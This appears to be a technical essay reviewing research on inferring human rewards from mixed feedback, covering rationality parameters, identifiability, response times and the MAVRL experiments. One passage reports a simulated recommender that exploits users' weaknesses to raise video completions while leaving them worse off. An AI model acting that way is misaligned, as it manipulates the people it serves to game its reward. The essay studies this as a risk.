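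The best reply is that people only have to recognise some of their mistakes when they see all the relevant facts, and an experiment can test whether they do. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants whether they wanted certain rules to make choices on their behalf. One rule was that somebody who prefers A to B and B to C should get A rather than C. About 85% of participants accepted such rules, but only about 10% accepted the opposite rules, which were designed to be unappealing, so participants weren't just agreeing with everything.

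The participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't accepted it. When the researchers showed them the conflicts, they changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and kept both in just over a third. This suggests that many people regard some of their own choices as errors, by a standard they have accepted themselves. A robot could do the same by showing someone that their demonstrations conflict with their comparisons and asking which they want to change.

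Later experiments make the answers look less dependable. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the unappealing rules, let participants revise all their choices, and chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. Among violations with a clear interpretation, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, mistakes made up about 78% of the conflicts that participants resolved by changing either their choice or the rule. The gap between 30% and 78% is large, although the two figures cover different groups of choices.

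One pair of lotteries that Herweg and colleagues tested shows why it is hard to say what counts as a mistake. Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first adds a 42% chance of €9 and the second only a 38% chance. The second is worse, but someone may choose it on purpose to avoid regret. A single random number determines what both lotteries pay, and 20% of the time the first pays nothing while the second pays €30. Whether choosing the second is an error depends on whether avoiding regret is one of the things the person wants. Intentional cases outnumbered mistakes for the other kinds of violation they tested, but not for this one.

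Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data in *Reconsidering mistakes* and repeated part of the experiment with 451 people. They found that participants treated violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules. They suggest that people may not recognise when they have broken the more complicated rules, even when prompted. When someone doesn't report a mistake, that is therefore also ambiguous, because they may stand by the choice or may not have noticed that it broke a rule.

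Nielsen and Rehbeck explicitly assume that the revised choices are closer to what people want to express, since participants had more information when making them. This seems sensible, and it is a far weaker assumption than a complete model of human error. But we can't justify it from the choices alone, because a sufficiently perverse person would use the extra information to replace a good choice with a bad one.

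### What has to be assumed instead

The theorem applies when the observer allows every conceivable planner, which nobody who builds a robot does, so it doesn't rule out reward learning. Armstrong and Mindermann also say that their result is no reason for despair, and they propose looking for the smallest set of normative assumptions that would let an observer infer the rest from data. A normative assumption favours one explanation over another when both predict the same behaviour, so observing that behaviour can't confirm or refute the assumption.

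Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, express the need for such assumptions in terms of information. Several pairs of planner and reward function lead to the same policy, so identifying the pair takes more information than identifying the policy:

H(R, p) > H(π)

Here H is entropy, the observer's uncertainty before learning the answer. They suggest supplying the missing information as labelled examples. One example is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. A full list would be far too long to write by hand.

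Some very general assumptions rule out the strangest readings of a person's behavior. The table applies four of them to the degenerate and reversed readings of a person who usually chooses well but sometimes makes mistakes.

| Assumption | Indifferent | Greedy | Anti-greedy | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a different reward, the person would act differently | Removed | Fits | Fits | Fits |
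| The reward depends only on what the robot does | Fits | Removed | Removed | Fits |
| The person makes some mistakes | Removed | Removed | Fits | Fits |
| The person does better than chance | Removed | Fits | Removed | Removed |

The theorem still applies if we assume that people would act differently with a different reward. This assumption excludes one degenerate reading, the indifferent planner, but not a planner that returns the observed behaviour for one reward function and behaves optimally for all others. Since we can choose that one reward function freely, every reward function still fits the observed behaviour.

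Jeon and colleagues' framework already assumes that the reward depends only on what the robot does, so an observer can't explain a press of the stop button by saying that the person simply enjoys pressing it. But this assumption rules out the greedy reading only if the person's feedback is somewhat inconsistent. If a single reward function makes every one of their choices the best available, the observer can still conclude that they never make mistakes.

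Assuming that people make some mistakes but do better than chance rules out all four readings, and few people would dispute either part of that assumption. But it still leaves much undecided. If someone drives the robot straight across the rug 9% of the time, those crossings could be mistakes, or the person could have wanted the robot to arrive sooner on those occasions.

People separate wants from errors by judging which influences ought to matter. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* describes three versions of an anchoring experiment. In the first, people pay more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. In the second, they pay more because the seller complimented them instead of insulting them. The third is the same as the second, except that the exchange is broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call the first effect a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second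 somewhere in between. The change in what people pay could be identical in all three, so these classifications depend on our views about what people may reasonably care about.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies users who repeatedly choose between options with unknown success rates, while an observer sees only the choices. If a user fails to notice a fifth of all successes, an option that works half the time seems to them to work 40% of the time. They then behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option really works 40% of the time, so the observer cannot tell which of the two they are watching.

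Interventions can also expose confirmation bias. Suppose the observer makes an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user abandons it, while a user with a strong enough confirmation bias discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite number of forced failures can distinguish these two users as reliably as the observer likes, if the user was already confident in the option. The test works because the observer has only two kinds of user to consider and knows what confirmation bias looks like. It can't distinguish the user who overlooks successes from the unbiased one, because both see every failure. Armstrong and Mindermann's imaginary observer already knows how the person would respond to every intervention, so experiments can't help unless somebody also restricts the planners.

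Looking inside a person's head would provide evidence that isn't in their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob, and decides to call. She may want to win Bob's money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and in this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls when it is low, she wants Bob to win. An observer who could read her decision procedure could tell the difference, but only by assuming that the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, and working out the labels is most of the problem for a human brain.

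Learning too much about how people err also carries a risk. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommendation system that earned a reward whenever a user watched a video to the end. When the system had information about both the user's preferences and their weaknesses, users finished about 77% of the videos but ended up worse off than if they had done something else. When a system always picked the video the user would most enjoy, users finished only 46% but ended up better off. This result follows from the goal they gave the recommender, but it is a reason to prefer assumptions that let us infer what people want without modeling their weaknesses in detail.

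Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion, without the formal theorem, in a forum essay on the "easy goal inference problem". This version of the problem gives the observer unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, yet Christiano still considers it wide open. More data and better learning methods make predictions of behaviour more accurate, but a robot that predicts a person perfectly can only imitate them, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the robot needs an error model, which Christiano calls "the main affair", to tell it which parts of their behaviour to leave out.

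Christiano accepts that simple error models have been good enough so far in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally. These models may work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Crossing a room with a rug in it is a very narrow domain, so it may be enough to assume that the person does better than chance in each feedback type. Comparisons and stops then jointly narrow the possible weights, as they do when every planner is a Boltzmann choice with a positive β.

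## Whether combined data can reveal the rationality parameters

Suppose each feedback type is a Boltzmann choice with its own positive, unknown β. Ghosal and colleagues would measure the βs by calibration. Without calibration, ordinary feedback can often reveal the relative sizes of the βs, because all the types depend on the same reward function, but it can't reveal the absolute size of any of them.

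### One free unit

The trade-off between β and the size of the reward extends to any number of feedback types. If we multiply the reward function by a positive number a and divide every β by a, the two changes cancel:

(βᵢ / a) · (a · r(ψᵢ(c))) = βᵢ · r(ψᵢ(c))

The probabilities stay the same for every feedback type, so no amount of feedback can determine a. This scale symmetry holds for language too, because the average reward of the behaviours that obey an instruction is also multiplied by a. It also holds when the person chooses which type of feedback to give. Each Vᵢ in the formula for that choice is an average reward, so it is multiplied by a as well, and dividing β₀ by a cancels this.

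The same scaling factor a applies to every feedback type. With ten types, the symmetry therefore hides only the overall scale of the βs, and the data might still reveal the nine ratios between them. Setting one β to 1 only chooses a unit for the reward. Setting two of them to 1 also assumes that the person chooses equally reliably in both types. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) presents the standard Bradley–Terry model without β, which fixes the unit, so comparisons determine the model's scores up to an added constant.

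The remaining unit still matters to a robot that has to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

### What a new feedback type adds

Let Fᵢ be the feasible reward set for feedback type i when βᵢ can be any positive number. If each type has its own β, the set for all the data is still the overlap of the separate ones:

F = F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ Fₙ

Any reward function that fits all the data must fit each type of feedback, so it belongs to every Fᵢ. Conversely, if a reward function belongs to every Fᵢ, then for each type there is some βᵢ with which it fits that type's data. The observer can use all of these values at once because βᵢ appears only in the likelihood for type i, so the reward function fits all the data. A new type with an unknown β therefore never enlarges the set of reward functions that fit all the data, and it might not shrink it.

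If all the feedback types had to share one β, the set could be smaller than this intersection, because a single value would have to fit every type. But that extra narrowing would come from assuming that the βs are equal.

In the rug example, suppose that going round the rug is worth 1, standing still 0 and driving straight across −1. After a great many comparisons, we know that the person prefers going round to going straight across 88% of the time, and prefers standing still to going straight across 73% of the time. The log-odds are 2 and 1. The person also stops the robot on 62% of the occasions when it sets off straight across, which gives log-odds of 0.5. Write d₁ for the reward gap between going round and going straight across, and d₂ for the gap between standing still and going straight across:

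β_comparison · d₁ = 2

β_comparison · d₂ = 1

β_stop · d₂ = 0.5

The two comparison equations show that d₁ is twice d₂. The last two equations involve the same gap, so the observer can infer without calibration that the β for stops is half the β for comparisons.

The stops have determined only their own β, though, and have added no information about the reward. On their own they show that d₂ is positive, which the comparisons had already shown. If the person had stopped the robot 90% of the time, the observer would have inferred a higher β for stops and the same reward.

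The stops become useful once they cover another reward gap. Suppose the robot sometimes heads for a freshly washed floor, which none of the comparisons included, and the person stops it 73% of the time. The log-odds are 1, twice as high as for the rug, so the gap between halting and crossing the wet floor is twice d₂. If the person had stopped the robot only at the wet floor, the observer couldn't have worked out the size of this gap. Log-odds of 0.5, for example, could mean a gap of 5 and a β of 0.1, or a gap of 0.1 and a β of 5.

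When the reward is a weighted sum of features, finding out whether the data are sufficient is a matter of counting. Write tᵢ for 1/βᵢ, and ΔΦ for the difference in features between two options. If type i shows log-odds of ℓ for those options, then

w · ΔΦ − ℓ · tᵢ = 0

This is a linear equation in the weights and the tᵢ. With d weights and n feedback types there are d + n unknowns, and the scale symmetry always leaves one free, so the observer needs d + n − 1 independent equations. A type that covers m independent gaps supplies at most m equations and adds one unknown, so it can remove at most m − 1 unknowns. With a single gap, it removes none and shows only which option is better.

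Take the two weights from before, g for reaching the goal and c for each square of rug. One comparison frequency and one stop frequency supply two equations, but the observer needs three. All the people in this table prefer going round the rug to going straight across 88% of the time, with a β of 1 for comparisons, and stop a straight crossing 62% of the time. A second stop frequency separates them:

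| Value of the goal, g | Cost per square of rug, c | β for stops | Chance of stopping a robot going round the rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 38% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 18% |

If the person stops the robot 38% of the time when it is going round, the goal is worth one square of rug, and the β for stops is half the β for comparisons. Here the comparisons and stops never covered the same pair of options, but they are linked because the reward gap between going round and going straight across, which the comparisons cover, is the sum of the two gaps that the stops cover.

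All this assumes that the observer knows the frequencies exactly. With 100 stops and 100 comparisons on the shared gap, the estimated ratio of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.24, so the true ratio could be almost anything from 0 to 1. Cutting the error to 0.06 would take about 1,600 of each, far more feedback than most people would give a household robot.

### Several experts comparing the same routes

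Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, prove a general version of this result for experts who all give comparisons. Expert k prefers route x to route y with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βₖ · [R(x) − R(y)]))

Some experts may be saboteurs, so βₖ can be negative as well as positive or zero. The theorem has two conditions:

- A chain of comparisons connects every route to every other, and an expert whose β isn't zero made each comparison in the chain.
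- A chain also connects all the experts whose β isn't zero. Any two neighbours in it have judged at least one pair of routes in common, and the two routes in that pair differ in reward.

If both hold, and if (R, β) and (R′, β′) predict the same answers, then for some number b and some a other than zero,

R′ = a · R + b and β′ₖ = βₖ / a for every expert k

The proof starts from the fact that the logistic formula gives a different probability for every value of β times the gap, so each expert's answers fix that product for every pair they have judged. Any other reward function that fits the same answers must therefore multiply all the gaps one expert has judged by the same number. Two experts who have judged the same pair must share that number because the gap is the same, so the number is the same for all experts linked by the chain. Adding up the gaps along the chain of routes then gives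 the reward of every route, up to an additive constant.

If nobody had compared upstairs routes with downstairs ones, the chain of routes would be broken, and an observer could add 5 to the reward of every upstairs route without changing any prediction. Without the chain of experts, one expert's gaps might be stretched relative to another's. Shared pairs are the simplest way to prevent this, though the stops and comparisons in the last table show that they aren't always necessary.

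Pukdee and colleagues show that the amount of data an observer needs to learn from comparisons depends on how well the comparisons connect the options and how decisive the preferences are. The theorem requires only one shared pair, but when two experts share only one, any error in judging that pair affects the whole comparison between them.

The theorem allows a to be negative. Hosseini and colleagues remove all of the scale symmetry except the sign by fixing the largest absolute value of β at 1. This leaves two explanations, the correct one and one in which the reward and every β have the opposite sign. A robot that learned the reversed reward would trust the saboteurs, distrust everyone else and pursue the worst outcomes.

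Hosseini and colleagues rely on the majority to choose between the two explanations. Their program starts with a reward of zero for everything and equal trust in all experts, so its first update works much like a vote. Once the learned reward favors some options over others, experts who consistently disagree with it get a negative β, and the program treats their answers as reversed. They tested this on different mixtures of four simulated experts, with 200 runs per mixture. Each expert judged 256 pairs of routes. Reliable experts had a β of 1, random ones 0 and adversarial ones −1.

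| Experts | Correct sign, starting from zero reward | Correct sign, starting from a large random reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

The program that started from zero followed the majority every time, whether it was right or wrong. A large random starting reward gave the program an arbitrary direction before anybody had voted, and the trust updates then often reinforced that direction. Smaller random starts did little harm. With ten experts, the program that started from zero found the correct sign in about 99% of runs in which reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones.

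These simulations don't test the theorem, because no two experts compared the same pair of routes. The experts were linked only through a reward formula with 16 shared parameters, which let the program apply what it learned from one expert's routes to another's. Hosseini and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't cover this case.

They also found that a consistently wrong expert can be more useful than a random one. In a simulated walking task with 500 comparisons, a team of two reliable and three random experts produced an average score of 263. Replacing one random expert with an adversarial one raised the average to 533, because the program can reverse answers that are reliably wrong but can't learn anything from random ones.

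### From experts to feedback types

The proof uses only the product of β and the reward gap, so each "expert" could be a feedback type, as long as its data give the log-odds between pairs of behaviours. Demonstrations of whole routes meet this condition, because how often the person demonstrates one route relative to another depends only on β and the reward gap between them. Demonstrations therefore share a pair with every comparison of routes that the person could have driven. Stops share fewer pairs with comparisons, because one of the options is always a halted robot, but an engineer can create shared pairs by including halted routes in the comparisons. The theorem as stated doesn't cover instructions, because they represent averages over several behaviours, but instructions still supply linear equations of the kind counted above.

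In *Relatively Rational*, Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024) jointly estimate what a group of trainers value and how rational each trainer is. They find the ratios between the trainers' rationality parameters from ordinary choices, without calibration data, and the values they learned led to better performance than those learned by methods that treated all trainers as equally rational. They assume that the trainers share the same values, which is doubtful for a group of people but much easier to accept for different types of feedback from one person, such as comparisons and stops.

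Majority voting is harder to justify across feedback types than across experts. Four experts may make independent mistakes, but one person with the wrong idea about the rug will carry it into their comparisons, stops and instructions. With only two types, there may be no majority. Assuming that every β is positive settles the sign directly, but it would be reckless for a crowd that might contain saboteurs.

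We can also be less sure that two feedback types concern the same gap. When two experts judge the same pair of recordings, the gap is the same because they share a reward function. A stop and a comparison share a gap only if the grounding function is right. If the person presses the button to get the robot off the rug, and the model treats the press as a request to stay there, the equations use one symbol for two different gaps. The estimated ratio between the βs is then wrong, and so is the estimate of every gap that only the stops cover.

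The theorem also assumes that each expert has a single β for all pairs. But a person may react well when the robot moves slowly and badly when it moves fast. A ratio learned from slow approaches to the rug then won't apply to fast approaches to the wet floor. If β could differ for every question, as Xing allows, a shared pair would reveal the ratio only for that pair. Economists similarly assume constant noise within each source when they pool surveys with records of real purchases.

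### Constants that set the unit

The scale symmetry holds only if everything measured in units of reward is multiplied by a. Many likelihoods contain a constant in these units that the engineer has fixed, and that constant sets the scale of the reward. The data then determine β only relative to the constant, although they appear to determine β itself.

The model of a stop has no such constant as long as it contains only the two options. But suppose the engineer adds a small cost k for the effort of pressing the button:

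log-odds of stopping = β · (gap − k)

If k, the effort of pressing the button, can vary, multiplying both k and the rewards by a while dividing β by a leaves the predictions unchanged. If the engineer fixes k at 0.1, doubling the rewards and halving β changes the predictions. The rewards are then measured relative to the effort of pressing the button, so their weights are only as accurate as the engineer's guess of 0.1.

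Ratings need thresholds. In a common model, the person gives a route at least j stars with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r − τⱼ]))

where τⱼ is the reward at which a rating of j stars or more becomes as likely as not. The symmetry holds if the thresholds can stretch with the rewards. Rating one route then reveals only where the thresholds lie relative to that route, and each further route reveals β times one more gap, just as comparisons would. If the engineer instead places the thresholds at rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, a star becomes the unit.

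Thresholds can also be added deliberately to fix the reward's scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes reward models that predict both the average reward for a language model's response and how much that reward varies. Preferences alone can't identify these models, so the paper proposes adding two yes-or-no labels per response, recording whether its value exceeds a lower and a higher threshold. If the values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the share of "yes" answers at a threshold τ determines (μ − τ)/s. Two thresholds give two equations, which determine μ and s in units of the distance between the thresholds. For household feedback, a robot could ask whether a route is acceptable and whether it is good. The answers would provide a common unit only if the person applied the same two standards throughout.

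With demonstrations, whether the symmetry holds depends on how the model treats later choices. It holds exactly if the person chooses among whole routes. It also holds for positive a if the person chooses step by step and values each step by the best outcome it can lead to, since doubling the rewards doubles those values. The maximum-entropy model adds a bonus for keeping options open. With the bonus's weight fixed at 1, a junction leading to two equally good routes is worth log 2, or about 0.69, more than a junction leading to only one such route. Suppose each of the two routes is worth 2, and another junction leads to one route worth 2.69. The person is then indifferent between the junctions. If the rewards double, the junctions are worth 4.69 and 5.38, so the person favours the single route, whatever their β. They would remain indifferent if the bonus's weight doubled too, so fixing that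 weight sets the unit of reward.

Stepwise demonstrations can also distinguish a reward and its β from the same pair with both signs reversed. Suppose that turning left lets the person choose between going round the rug, worth 2, and straight across it, worth 0, while turning right leads only over the corner, worth 1. If the person values each turn by the best outcome it allows, they turn left 73% of the time at β = 1. With the rewards reversed and β at −1, the best outcome is worth 0 on the left and −1 on the right. The person now tends to pick the worse option, so they turn left only 27% of the time. The demonstrations therefore exclude this reversed person, who expects to choose well later but chooses badly now, but not Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner, which pursues the opposite of its reward at every stage.

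An engineer can check whether a model has a hidden reward scale by doubling the reward, halving every β and seeing whether any predicted probability changes. If one does, the meaning of the βs depends on some other number in the program.

### Response times

People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other, so the time they take is evidence about the size of the gap. The most widely used account is the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence starts at zero and fluctuates randomly, with an average drift of v per second towards the better option. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a boundary at b or −b, and b is larger for more cautious people.

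Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, set the drift equal to the reward gap. The probability of choosing the better option is then 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)), which is the Boltzmann formula with β equal to 2b. Choices depend only on the product bv, but response times don't. The average evidence at the moment of decision equals the drift multiplied by the average time. It also equals b multiplied by the difference between the chances of reaching the two boundaries, which is tanh(bv). The average response time is therefore

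T = (b / v) · tanh(bv)

Suppose the person prefers the route round the rug 88% of the time, so that bv is 1. If the caution b and the gap v are both 1, the person takes 0.76 seconds on average to choose. If b is 2 and v is 0.5, the person still prefers that route 88% of the time but takes about 3 seconds. Measuring response times can therefore separate two explanations that fit the choices equally well.

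Echenique and colleagues prove that response times can reveal the boundary and the average reward gap even when many anonymous people answer one question each and have different preferences. Their method estimates the boundary from the fastest answers, which become rarer as the boundary moves further away. It requires everyone to have the same boundary. If boundaries vary, the estimate tends towards the lowest one in the population. If they vary with something observable, such as the type of task or the annotation interface, they suggest estimating a boundary for each group. Estimating one for each feedback type would give each type its own β without an assigned reward.

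Setting the drift equal to the reward gap is a problem because a difference in reward is probably easier to see when watching two finished routes side by side than when watching a robot set off. Suppose the drift for type i is kᵢ times the gap, where kᵢ describes how clearly the person sees the difference. Then βᵢ is 2bᵢkᵢ. Response times reveal bᵢ, the person's caution, and with the choices they reveal kᵢ times the gap. But the observer can't separate kᵢ from the gap, so one number remains unknown for each feedback type. Response times link the types only if k is the same for all of them or if the types have gaps in common. If they have gaps in common, choices alone would reveal the ratio of the βs. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) likewise sets the drift equal to the reward gap and fixes the amount of noise.

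The test on human data doesn't settle whether combined data can reveal the rationality parameters. Echenique and colleagues used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. Their estimate of the average preferences from choices and response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, compared with about 0.993 from choices alone. But they computed the target from each participant's choices and compared only the direction of the weights, so the experiment shows that response times improve the estimated trade-offs, but it doesn't show that they recover the scale.

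*Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) gives a more general result that needs neither the Boltzmann formula nor the drift-diffusion model. It starts from the fact that, without assumptions about noise, choices reveal nothing about preferences, not even which of two options is better. In one of its examples, a person whose taste for risk varies from moment to moment chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. They take the sure payment 60% of the time, but the gamble is worth slightly more to them on average, because they like it a great deal on the occasions when they choose it.

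Response times can reveal such cases if larger momentary gaps lead to faster choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a person prefers x to y if, for every time limit, they have chosen x within that limit at least as often as y. This rules out a few intense preferences for y outweighing many mild ones for x. If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank options that the person has never compared. If someone is slow to choose going round the rug over clipping its corner, but quick to choose going round over going straight across, they probably prefer clipping the corner to going straight across. The exact test compares particular percentiles of the response times, because averages can mislead.

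These results replace an assumption about noise with one about speed, but they don't determine the unit of reward. If we double every reward and all the noise, and assume the person needs twice the gap between options to decide equally fast, the choices and response times stay the same. The model also rules out the reversed person, because it assumes that people pick whichever option seems better at that moment.

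For response times to help with combined feedback, the relation between reward gaps and speed would have to be the same across feedback types, and there is good reason to doubt that. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) notes that response times also depend on how quickly each annotator works and how complex the task is. Its method therefore compares times only within similar groups, such as the answers of one annotator, and trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the faster answers in a group. On simulated choices, this matched the accuracy of the standard method with 61–83% of the data. The method succeeds by not comparing times between groups, but a robot using response times to link comparisons with stops would have to do so.

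Stops are also harder to time than comparisons. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that response times can often be recovered from time stamps, even in experiments not designed to study them. A comparison can be timed from the end of the second route, but it is unclear when a person started to consider pressing the stop button, and if they never press it there is no response to time. Reaching for the button also takes time that isn't part of the decision. Echenique and colleagues show that even a constant delay of this kind ruins their basic estimate of the boundary. They can correct for a constant delay, but not yet for one that varies, as it would for someone who sometimes has to cross the room to reach the button.

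## What happens when an assumed parameter is wrong

Ordinary choices can reveal the ratio between two βs, but a precise estimate may take more than a thousand answers of each type. Most researchers therefore fix the βs in advance. If one of these values is wrong, the other feedback types may correct the error, or the error may spoil an otherwise good reward estimate.

### Why correct feedback dilutes an error

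Suppose again that reaching the goal is worth 1, that each square of rug costs 1, and that the person's β for stops is 0.2 while the observer assumes 1. The observer has already learned the cost of the rug from comparisons. From the stops alone, the observer would infer that the goal is worth 1.8. The person now also gives demonstrations, choosing among the three routes and standing still with a β of 1, which the observer knows. The demonstrations alone would give the correct value, and fitting both types together gives something in between:

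| Demonstrations for each stop | Inferred value of the goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 |

These are the values the observer would reach with unlimited feedback in each proportion. Collecting more of both types in the same proportion only makes the observer more certain of the wrong value. A type's influence on the result depends on how much of that feedback there is and on its assumed β, so assuming too high a β for the stops both distorts what the observer infers from them and gives them more weight.

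The robot's options determine whether the error matters. If the robot has to choose between crossing two squares of rug and standing still, it correctly stands still at all three values. If the rug is narrower and only 1.3 squares are in the way, the robot wrongly crosses at 1.5 or 1.8 but stands still at 1.1.

### One reward function for four feedback types

*MAVRL*, by Raphaël Baur and colleagues, provides the most direct test of a wrong constant in combined feedback. Their method infers one reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. A neural network takes a situation and an action and returns a normal distribution over the reward for that action. The distribution is wider where the feedback leaves the reward less certain. A second network estimates Q, the total reward if the robot takes the action and then acts as well as it can. The models of demonstrations and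 stops need Q because they score each action by its consequences.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of feedback of each type.
2. Draw a reward for every move in the batch from the first network's distributions.
3. Calculate how probable the feedback is under those rewards, using a separate likelihood for each type.
4. Adjust both networks to raise the sum of the log-likelihoods. One penalty keeps the reward distributions near a standard normal distribution. Another keeps the networks consistent, so that the reward for a move roughly equals its Q minus the discounted Q of the next move.

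Each likelihood has its own constants, and the method learns only some of them from the data:

| Feedback type | Likelihood | Fixed in the grid tests | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Boltzmann choice between two stretches of route | β = 5 | Nothing |
| Demonstrations | Boltzmann choice of each action, scored by Q | β = 10 | Nothing |
| Ratings | Ordered categories, from 1 to 5 | Amount of noise | Thresholds between ratings |
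| Stops | Chance of stopping rises as mistakes add up | λ and ρ | Nothing |

The stop model differs from Jeon and colleagues' choice between halting and carrying on. If the person hasn't yet stopped the robot, the chance that they do so at step τ is

1 − exp(−λ · Σ ρ^(τ−t) · Δₜ)

where the sum runs over the steps so far and Δₜ is how much worse the robot's action at step t was than the best one available. The constant λ sets how readily the person steps in, and ρ sets how quickly they forget earlier mistakes. In this model a stop is evidence that the robot has been acting badly, which a stop in Jeon and colleagues' model is not.

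The method spares engineers from choosing a weight for each feedback type by hand, but its fixed βs have much the same effect as such weights. Baur and colleagues nevertheless write, in a summary for general readers, that the model works out for itself how much each type should count. The rating model has no β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. Unlike a hand-picked weight, a β describes how a person behaves, so an engineer can measure it. Baur and colleagues note that the method could also infer the βs, given plausible priors, but they hold them fixed in their tests.

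### What the combination gained

Baur and colleagues used three ten-by-ten grids and three standard control tasks: swinging up a two-part pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. They trained a robot on each inferred reward and scored its behaviour under the true one. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches a robot trained on the true reward. Each score is an average over ten runs.

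| Task | Best single type | All four types | Separate models, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84 (stops) | 100 | 55 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 95 (demonstrations) | 100 | 94 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 (comparisons) | 95 | 47 |
| Pendulum | 100 (demonstrations) | 98 | Not reported |
| Pole | 100 (ratings) | 100 | Not reported |
| Spacecraft | 116 (demonstrations) | 94 | 60 |

The last column comes from training a separate reward model on each feedback type and averaging their predictions. This did worse in all four tasks where the researchers tried it. Each model has its own unit of reward, so a model whose numbers happen to be large can dominate the average. The models may also contain different self-cancelling bonuses for arriving at and leaving places, which don't affect behaviour when one model is used alone but can distort the average.

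The inferred rewards were inaccurate even when they produced good behaviour. Baur and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between the inferred and true rewards, which is 0 when the two differ only in units and self-cancelling bonuses. Combining all four types gave distances of 0.48, 0.38 and 0.52 on the three grids, compared with 0.59, 0.41 and 0.62 for the best single type on each. Two uncorrelated reward functions are about 0.71 apart, so even the combined estimates were far from the truth. A robot that relied on them in a different room might do much worse than its scores on these grids suggest. However, when Baur and colleagues made the robot's moves less predictable on two of the grids, the combined rewards held up better than those from single types.

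The test against single types isn't quite fair, because the combination had more data. On the grids, the combination used 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration, while the robot that learned only from comparisons had 64 of them. Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second test with the same total for every combination, 64 pieces of feedback in most tasks and 256 for the spacecraft. They used a search program to divide the total among the types.

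| Task | Best single type | Demonstrations and ratings | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 62 (ratings) | 99 | 62 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 70 (comparisons) | 88 | 53 |
| Grid with a trap | 75 (comparisons) | 56 | 46 |
| Spacecraft | 116 (demonstrations) | 101 | 112 |

Almost every combination scored close to 100 on the pendulum and the pole. On the grids, the advantage of using all four types disappeared, probably because the search had to spread a small budget too thinly. Demonstrations and ratings together did very well on two grids, so some combinations help even when the total is fixed. But the scores are noisy, and many on the cliff and sparse grids have standard errors of 10 or more. Demonstrations alone scored 45 on the cliff grid in this test and 80 in the main test, where the robot had only one demonstration. More demonstrations should not make a robot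 worse, so tuning and chance probably account for some of the differences.

### Feedback that is worse than the observer thinks

To test the effect of wrong constants, Baur and colleagues made the simulated person less reliable without changing the observer's assumptions. They lowered the true β to 0.01 for comparisons, where the observer assumed 5, and to 0.1 for demonstrations, where the observer assumed 10. In a comparison with a reward gap of 1, the person now picked the better option 50.2% of the time, rather than the 99.3% implied by the observer's β. The researchers also added noise to the ratings and made the person a twentieth as ready to stop the robot as the observer assumed.

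The table shows how much of its original score the robot kept when it learned only from the corrupted type and when it learned from all four types.

| Corrupted type | Cliff: alone | Cliff: all four | Sparse: alone | Sparse: all four | Trap: alone | Trap: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 79% | 90% | 25% | 90% | 55% | 96% |
| Ratings | 72% | 100% | 51% | 100% | 59% | 105% |
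| Stops | 35% | 100% | 22% | 90% | 100% | 105% |
| Demonstrations | 19% | 38% | 10% | 50% | 93% | 77% |
| Every type | – | 43% | – | 50% | – | 56% |

When comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted, the other types of feedback compensated well enough for the robot to keep at least 90% of its score. Corrupted demonstrations cut the score to 38% on the cliff grid and 50% on the sparse one. On those two grids, corrupting all four types lowered the score no further than corrupting the demonstrations alone.

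The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only ten runs. The average and standard error on the sparse grid match those of five complete successes and five complete failures, so bad demonstrations may have misled the robot entirely in some runs and hardly affected it in others.

The robot did worse with bad demonstrations than with none. On the cliff grid, robots that learned from two other types of feedback and no demonstrations scored between 72 and 92, while the robot that learned from all four types, including the bad demonstrations, scored 38. On the sparse grid, the robots without demonstrations scored between 71 and 85, and the robot with bad ones scored 50.

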